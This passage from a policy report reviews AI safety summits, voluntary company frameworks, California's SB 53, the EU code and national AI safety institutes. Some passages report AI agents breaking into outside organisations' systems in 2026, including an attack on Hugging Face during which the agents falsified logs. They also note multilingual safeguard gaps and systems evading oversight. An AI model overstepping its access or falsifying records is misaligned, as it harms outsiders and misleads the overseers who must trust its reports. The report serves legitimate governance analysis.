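Neither situation covers a close race against a careless rival, where a pause would probably be hardest and most valuable. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, and the latest *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has the appendix on competitors.

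GovAI notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. The company also promised a public risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. Governments could learn more from these reports than from the old pledge to pause, which gave them no information about a model until the company had to act on the pledge.

One company can reasonably make the argument about competition, but if every company did, the least careful developer would set the industry's standard, much as the most reluctant government does for a declaration that needs everyone's consent. Stelling and colleagues had already found several developers measuring their risks relative to competitors. The argument therefore supports a rule that binds all developers at once, and Anthropic itself concluded that outside bodies should decide whether a developer's case for safety is good enough.

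### The New Delhi pledges

Companies made new promises that same month, at the New Delhi summit, on quite different subjects. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* names four Indian participants: Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta also signed, according to TelecomLive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments consist of two voluntary pledges:

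- **"Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage":** companies will analyse how people use their systems and publish the results in anonymised, aggregated form. The purpose is to give governments evidence on jobs, skills, productivity and economic change.
- **"Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations":** companies will improve their tests of whether AI works well across languages, cultures and real-world uses.

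As the Indian minister presented them in The Statesman's *'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026), the New Delhi commitments concern usefulness and economic effects. Companies did not commit to setting a threshold or holding back a model, as they had in Seoul. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) is therefore generous in calling them "safety commitments".

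The second pledge could still improve safety indirectly. A model that refuses to help with a weapon in English might agree in a language its developer hardly tested, and a company that tests in 20 languages is more likely to notice the problem. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call the pledge clear but non-binding and credit it to years of research and advocacy on languages that AI handles badly.

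### From the Seoul text to the statute book

Legislators have taken up the Seoul duty to publish a framework in several places. The table follows it into the main texts.

| Text | What a developer must do | Legal force | Start | Link to Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" | Voluntary | Due by February 2025 | Original text |
| EU code of practice | Write a framework and supply it to the EU AI Office | Voluntary to sign, but a way to comply with the binding AI Act | 2 August 2025 for the Act's duties; fines possible a year later | Resemblance |
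| California, SB 53 | "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework | Binding; fines of up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | Cites company practice, not Seoul |
| New York, RAISE Act | Create and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks | Binding | 1 January 2027 | Resemblance |

Illinois legislators have taken up the same duty in SB 315.

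The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, its term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies only to these developers. A company that does not sign the code must show another way that it complies with the Act.

The code's rules on thresholds are stricter than the Seoul text. Signatories must define measurable "tiers" of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This prevents a developer from running out of thresholds as its models improve. Signatories also commit to base the decision to proceed with a model on whether they find its risks acceptable. This is the closest any of these laws or codes comes to the Seoul promise not to deploy, although the developer still makes the first judgement about what is acceptable.

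California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, does not include the companies' summit promise not to deploy. The duty to publish a framework applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must describe how they set thresholds and review their safeguards before releasing a model, but the law does not set the thresholds or specify what must happen when a model crosses one. A developer that makes an important change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

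Much of SB 53's force comes from requiring companies to comply with their own frameworks. A company that writes in its framework that it will pause in certain circumstances must do so or publicly change the framework. This also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. California therefore probably could not have fined Anthropic for breaking its pledge to pause, even if the pledge had stayed in that policy.

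Enforcement of California's SB 53 looks fairly weak. The largest fine for a violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom's view that the bill "does a little, not enough". In the EU, by contrast, the regulator receives the frameworks directly, and the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the public sees less because companies make these disclosures privately, according to *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

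The state laws also require companies to report serious incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* gives the deadline under New York's RAISE Act as 72 hours, and notes that the act lacks the whistleblower protections common elsewhere.

It is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 counts as an incident under SB 53. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and the agents hurt nobody. A model's deception of its own developer can also count if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke deception. OpenAI was testing hacking ability and the agents falsified logs, so a regulator could argue that the attack qualifies if the logs were meant to fool OpenAI. The company could reply that they were meant to fool someone else, or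 that the risk of catastrophe had not increased. A law with a simpler criterion, such as any unauthorised entry into an outsider's computers, would avoid this argument.

### Where did the legislators get the idea?

The clearest evidence comes from California's SB 53. In the bill's opening findings, legislators wrote that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The office of Wiener, who wrote the bill, said SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", meaning those of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither the findings nor the office's statement mentions Seoul.

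The findings do credit a group of experts Newsom appointed in September 2024, after he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier, stricter bill by Wiener. The group published its recommendations in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). The group may have drawn on the Seoul commitments, but legislators could also have learned about frameworks from the companies based in California.

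For the EU and New York, the only evidence that the summit promises shaped the rules is that the texts are similar. The EU code's measurable tiers resemble the Seoul thresholds, but they also resemble the capability levels that companies had been using since 2023, so the similarity doesn't show which the drafters followed. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that New York was still considering its own bill when California enacted SB 53, and Newsom had offered his state's law as a blueprint for others. A passage in a later state law that resembles the Seoul text could easily have come from California's law.

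Anthropic claims that voluntary policies, including its own, helped inform the EU code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The company has an interest in saying so, particularly in a post explaining why it was weakening one of those policies. Still, the California findings support the claim for SB 53.

The Seoul summit probably spread an existing practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had started writing frameworks on their own, and the other nine frameworks came later. Without Seoul, fewer companies would have had a framework, so legislators would have found it harder to call frameworks an industry practice.

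### Did the promises prepare the ground for law, or delay it?

One interpretation is that voluntary promises make a law easier to pass. Once a dozen companies have published frameworks, opponents can hardly claim that publishing one is impossible, and legislators have examples to copy. The companies that published little or nothing give legislators a reason to make publication mandatory. The California findings include both points in a single paragraph. Anthropic also supported the bill, presumably in part because a law would require its competitors to do what it already did.

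The second reading is that promises let governments put off harder decisions. SB 1047 failed four months after the Seoul summit. Its successor, SB 53, was much milder, and legislators weakened it further. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), they removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The final version required companies to do roughly what the better ones were already doing.

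But the evidence that the promises caused this is weak. The committee attributes the changes to "opposition concerns" and does not argue that voluntary commitments had made stronger rules unnecessary. Industry groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed even the weaker bill. Anthropic blamed slow government action on a political shift towards competitiveness and growth, which would have happened with or without the Seoul summit.

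The order of events also weakens both readings. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before Seoul, and the bill already included a requirement that developers write safety protocols, so he did not need the summit to give him the idea. The summit also did not stop him from trying again after the veto.

The first reading fits the duty to publish better than the second. California had a signed law 16 months after the Seoul promise, which is quick given that the state had just rejected a bill on the same subject. The second reading is more plausible for audits and for the promise not to deploy. Legislators who copy what companies already do are unlikely to require what companies avoid, and few of the frameworks provided for strong independent oversight. Voluntary practice can therefore limit what the law requires as well as form its basis, even if nobody intended it.

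From January 2027, California's emergency services office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents developers have reported. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. If the first summary includes none of these break-ins, legislators will have a good reason to widen the definition of an incident, and perhaps to bring back the audits.

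## Which national institutions and policies came out of the summits?

The AI safety institutes are the summits' clearest result inside national governments. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and other governments in Asia, Europe and North America followed. Most of these institutes cannot make a company hand over a model or delay its release. The summits have had much less influence on national laws, and the United States undid part of what began at Bletchley after a change of president.

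### Two institutes in one week

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced Britain's AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, six days before the summit opened. The United States announced its own during the summit, according to IET's *UK and US launch AI safety institutes*. Britain formally launched its institute on the second day. By then it had agreed partnerships with the American institute and with Singapore, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, so officials must have done much of the work before the delegates arrived.

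Sunak (2023) argued for a British institute in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given at the Royal Society. He said that only the companies building AI models were testing them for safety, and that they should not be "marking their own homework". He also said it was too early to regulate, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. He therefore wanted to build the expertise inside government first. He offered the institute as an alternative to regulation, so it began without legal powers.

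The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that assigned NIST work on how to test models. The summit therefore probably influenced the institute's timing and name more than its tasks.

### The countries that followed

Japan opened an AI safety institute in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. Canada promised one that April and opened it in November with C$50 million for five years, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. The European Union gave the role to its AI Office, founded in May 2024. South Korea opened an institute six months after it hosted the Seoul summit. India, which co-chaired the Paris summit, announced one on 30 January 2025, and France created its own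 the next day, ten days before the summit.

Several of these dates fall close to a summit that the country was hosting or chairing. Hosting may have encouraged governments to set up an institute, or at least to do it sooner, because a host without one would have looked unprepared.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in 10 countries besides Britain, many of them set up with British help. The number depends on whether looser bodies, such as China's safety association, are included.

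### What the institutes can do

When the British government began building its testing team in June 2023, the responsible department employed one AI researcher. Less than a year later the team had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), and the institute now has more than 100 staff. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), even though most of the leading developers are American.

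In October 2026 the British government promised its institute another £120 million, as AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. Two days earlier, governments and companies had taken websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The £120 million was part of a package of more than £415 million for AI security, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). The package also included a biosecurity laboratory, to which OpenAI and Anthropic were contributing up to £200 million in credits and access to their models. These contributions reduce the laboratory's running costs but make the government more dependent on companies it may later want to restrain.

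The institute has found it easier to obtain money than access to models. After Bletchley, British MPs understood that developers had agreed to submit new models to the institute before release. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that by May 2024 the institute had been unable to test some of them. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wanted the next government to name the developers that refused access.

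Access later improved. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that a minister told Parliament the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they released their models, including Anthropic over its Mythos model. "Engaged" could mean a phone call or a month of testing, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute's pre-release tests found dozens of vulnerabilities.

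The institute cannot do much if a company disagrees with its findings. Suppose its biologists test a new model and conclude that it could guide a competent student through making a dangerous virus. The company repeats the test, gets a weaker result and decides to release the model. The biologists can explain their reasoning to the company and warn ministers, but neither the institute nor ministers have a specific power to stop the release.

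The EU's AI Office is the main exception. It has more legal power than the British institute because it also enforces the AI Act and can demand information from developers, but it can make little use of its right to examine models without staff who know how to test them.

### The network and its joint tests

At the Seoul summit, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a text supporting cooperation between institutes. Six months later, officials launched an international network in San Francisco. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Kenya had not signed the Seoul text, and two of the signatories, Germany and Italy, did not join the network.

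In the first joint exercise, in 2024, testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, on general knowledge, accuracy and performance in several languages. Small differences in method affected the results, and such differences can change a government's view of a model.

For example, two institutes might give a model the same hacking task, which it completes on 20% of attempts. The first institute allows one attempt and reports a success rate of 20%. The second allows ten and counts the task as done if any attempt works. If the attempts are independent, its figure is:

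1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

One institute tells its minister that the model usually fails, while the other tells its minister that the model nearly always succeeds. Both are right, but they measured different things. The second figure is the better guide to misuse in this case because a patient criminal can try ten times.

The second exercise covered ten languages, and the testers found that the strength of a model's safeguards varied by language. They also found that an AI model's grades for the answers did not always match those of human reviewers. In 2025 the members moved on to AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The testers were more interested in how to run such tests than in the scores. None of the three exercises was meant to decide whether a model was safe enough to release.

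In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new focus reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The old name had also become awkward, because Britain had changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025 and the United States had dropped "Safety" from its institute's name that June. American preferences very likely played some part in the change.

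Britain also became the network's coordinator. Brookings wrote three months later that the American centre still convened the network, but this seems to have been out of date.

The members met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guidance document, described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, recording what they did and making results comparable. It also covers *capability elicitation*, which means working hard enough with a model to find out what it can do. Evaluators who skip this step may wrongly report that a model is harmless because they prompted it poorly.

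Three members also published their own papers. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and surroundings, instead of the model alone. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible about a test while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon. France's institute advised evaluators with little time or money to ask first what decision their results could change.

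These papers are useful, and the network's members plan further guidance on agents. But the network has no authority over companies, and its American member has stopped publishing research. After three years, governments have a clearer idea of how to test models together than of how they would respond if a model failed.

### Would Britain's institute have existed without the summit?

The institute grew out of an earlier body, the Foundation Model Taskforce, so the order of events matters:

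- **24 April 2023:** The government gives the Taskforce £100 million.
- **7 June:** The government announces the summit.
- **18 June:** It appoints Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the Taskforce.
- **7 September:** Hogarth renames it the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- **26 October:** Sunak announces the institute.
- **2 November:** The Taskforce becomes the institute, on the last day of the summit.

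The money and the team were in place before the summit, which is the best evidence that Britain did not need a summit to create the institute. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* cited the Taskforce as a reason Britain was well placed to host. In October, Sunak said the steps already taken had made it possible to "go even further" and create the institute. He had good reason to present the institute as a success of his summit, so his crediting the Taskforce is more credible. The institute also kept the Taskforce's chair and advisory board.

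But in April, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the Taskforce's job was to build "sovereign" British capabilities and spread the use of AI through the economy. The money was for infrastructure and public procurement, and the first pilots in public services were due within six months. The plan included safety, mainly so that the public and businesses would trust the technology. Testing American companies' models for dangerous abilities was not yet part of the Taskforce's job.

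Eleven days after announcing the summit, the UK government shifted its stated priorities, making safety research "in the run up to" the summit a "key focus", according to its *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. AI companies had also promised early or priority access to their models.

Hogarth then used the summit as a deadline. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) told potential recruits that the summit was eight weeks away and that this was "a critical moment" to influence AI safety. At that point its researchers had about 50 years of combined experience with frontier AI. By 30 October, according to Hogarth (2023), they had 150 years, and the taskforce had 11 partner organisations and research to show on the summit's first day.

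The summit and the Taskforce's new job may also have had the same cause. In May 2023, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and at the end of the month dozens of experts warned that AI could endanger humanity. If this alarmed Sunak, he might have turned the Taskforce towards safety even if he had never planned the Bletchley summit.

If Sunak had cancelled the summit in September, the institute would probably have opened anyway, perhaps a few months later and under another name. The researchers were already at work, and the companies had promised access. It is much less certain that the institute would have opened if he had never planned a summit. The Taskforce might have spent most of its money on British models for hospitals and schools, with a small safety team attached.

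Britain would probably have had a team for testing models by 2024 even without the summit. The summit most likely led Britain to set the team up earlier, make it larger and focus it more on extreme risks, and gave other governments an occasion to copy it. The evidence for the summit's influence is partial, and it is stronger for the institute's work than for its existence.

### Britain has an institute but no frontier AI law

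The institute has remained in place through two changes of prime minister and one change of governing party. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved responsibility for it to his own office, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. In the same announcement, the government created a new AI taskforce to promote growth and improve public services, much like the April 2023 taskforce.

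No UK legislation has followed. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described the government as drafting a bill on the public-safety risks of frontier AI. But when an MP asked in July 2025 whether the AI Security Institute would get statutory powers, Clark (2025) answered for the government in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. For instance, a hospital regulator would oversee a diagnostic tool. That approach doesn't cover a model that causes harm before anyone has bought it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

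MPs returned to the subject in November 2026, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised the institute but found ten gaps around it. These include no right to see models, no duty to report incidents and no power to halt a release. Developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but each company applied its own threshold and judged for itself whether it had met that threshold.

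The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. It also wants a regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause dangerous training or prohibit a release. Separation makes sense because engineers may speak less openly to the institute's scientists if those scientists can also shut down their project. But the regulator would then need its own technical staff or have to rely on the institute's judgement.

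Ministers have started with a smaller step, saying on 12 October that they would explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, to protect services such as hospitals from AI systems that evade human oversight. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) adds that they would look at how to report serious incidents and near misses. It also says the institute was testing the latest models after work with developers and the US government. If the US government has a say in which foreign officials see American models, a British law on access might not be enough.

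These plans are much more clearly a response to the incidents of 2026 than to any summit. Britain is now trying to take its national policy to the G20. On 30 November, Burnham said he would use the 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He had asked the institute to publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks, and promised that it would publish proposed international standards before the G20 met in Miami. He also offered its expertise to other countries. The institute, which opened at an earlier summit, is therefore helping to write the G20's agenda.

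### The United States changes course

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025. That June his administration turned the safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it renamed the body again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By November the centre had no permanent head, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften its findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped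 publishing its reports on AI systems.

This is the clearest case of national politics reversing a summit outcome, but the reversal is incomplete. The centre kept its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 it announced similar ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It now has formal access to more companies than it had under Biden, but few staff to use that access.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for the government to see AI models before release. Tanner and colleagues explain that officials use a classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days of access to those models. The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval.

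It also does not specify what officials should do with those 30 days. It never directly mentions testing. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency in charge, and gives NIST, the centre's parent, only a consultative role. Officials could learn that a model is dangerous only if somebody decides to test it, and it was unclear whether the centre would have that job.

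There is no evidence that the order came from Bletchley, although leaders there also discussed government testing before release. The order's emphasis on software flaws and critical infrastructure suggests that worries about cyberattacks better explain it. Later that month, the administration restricted two Anthropic models, which shows that it can act forcefully against a developer even though its regular system is voluntary.

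In late September, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord. AP reported at the time that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. An outside auditor could improve on the companies' earlier promises, but no court can enforce the accord. The summer's incidents are a better explanation for the accord than the New Delhi declaration is.

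### South Korea, Japan and India

South Korea has the most developed law of the three, but work on it started before any summit. A parliamentary subcommittee approved an AI bill in February 2023. The bill lapsed in May 2024, when the National Assembly's term ended, about a week after the Seoul summit. The next Assembly passed the AI Basic Act that December, 12 days after impeaching Yoon Suk-yeol, the president who had hosted the summit. The law took effect in January 2026.

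The law requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life. It also covers AI used in sensitive areas such as health care, and gives the national safety institute a legal basis. The largest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which would have little effect on a frontier developer. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

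The Seoul summit may have helped the bill by making AI safety a matter of national prestige. But the duty on large models could just as easily have come from the EU's AI Act, which also sets a threshold based on computing power. The summit's influence is easier to see in the institute than in the rest of the law.

At the Bletchley summit, Japan's government welcomed the British institute, and it announced its own the following month, so imitation is a good explanation for the Japanese institute. Japan's AI law of May 2025 has a different background. It promotes research and use, and lets the government investigate harmful cases and advise companies, but it contains no fines. It also requires officials to write guidelines in keeping with international norms. Japan had led the G7's work on such norms in 2023 through the Hiroshima process, which was also voluntary. However, Japan preferred light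 regulation before that process began, and this preference may explain the voluntary approach in both.

India set up its institute as a network of universities and research bodies instead of a single laboratory. It announced the institute shortly before the Paris summit, which suggests that the summit had some influence, but India also wanted tests suited to its own languages and society. In November 2025 the government published guidelines that relied mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures. The New Delhi declaration took much the same approach three months later, so India's policy probably shaped that summit more than the reverse.

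### How strong is the evidence?

In the table, "strong" means the forum's own text called for the measure and governments then carried it out. "Partial" means the timing or content fits, but there is another good explanation. "None" means there is no public evidence of a link.

| Country | Measure | Forum linked to it | Evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten members | Network of institutes, 2024 | Seoul summit | Strong | Leaders called for cooperation, and officials launched the network six months later |
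| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Bletchley summit | Partial | The Taskforce came first, but the summit sped up its safety work |
| United Kingdom | Possible rules on loss of control in a cyber bill, 2026 | None | None | Ministers were responding to incidents |
| United States | AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Bletchley summit | Partial | NIST already had related work; a later president changed the institute's purpose |
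| United States | Executive Order 14409, 2026 | None | None | Voluntary access, mainly for cybersecurity |
| United States | White House accord, 2026 | None | None | Followed the summer's incidents |
| Canada | AI safety institute, 2024 | Bletchley summit | Partial | Promised five months after Bletchley and before Seoul |
| France | National evaluation institute, 2025 | Paris summit | Partial | Created ten days before France hosted |
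| South Korea | AI safety institute, 2024 | Seoul summit | Partial | Opened six months after South Korea hosted, but other countries already had one |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force 2026 | Seoul summit | Partial | Gives the institute a legal basis, but the bill predates the summits |
| Japan | AI safety institute, 2024 | Bletchley summit | Partial | Announced a month after Bletchley |
| Japan | AI law, 2025 | G7 Hiroshima process | Partial | Refers to international norms, but fits Japan's older approach |
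| India | AI safety institute, 2025 | Paris summit | Partial | Announced shortly before a summit that India co-chaired |
| India | AI governance guidelines, 2025 | New Delhi summit | None | The guidelines came first |
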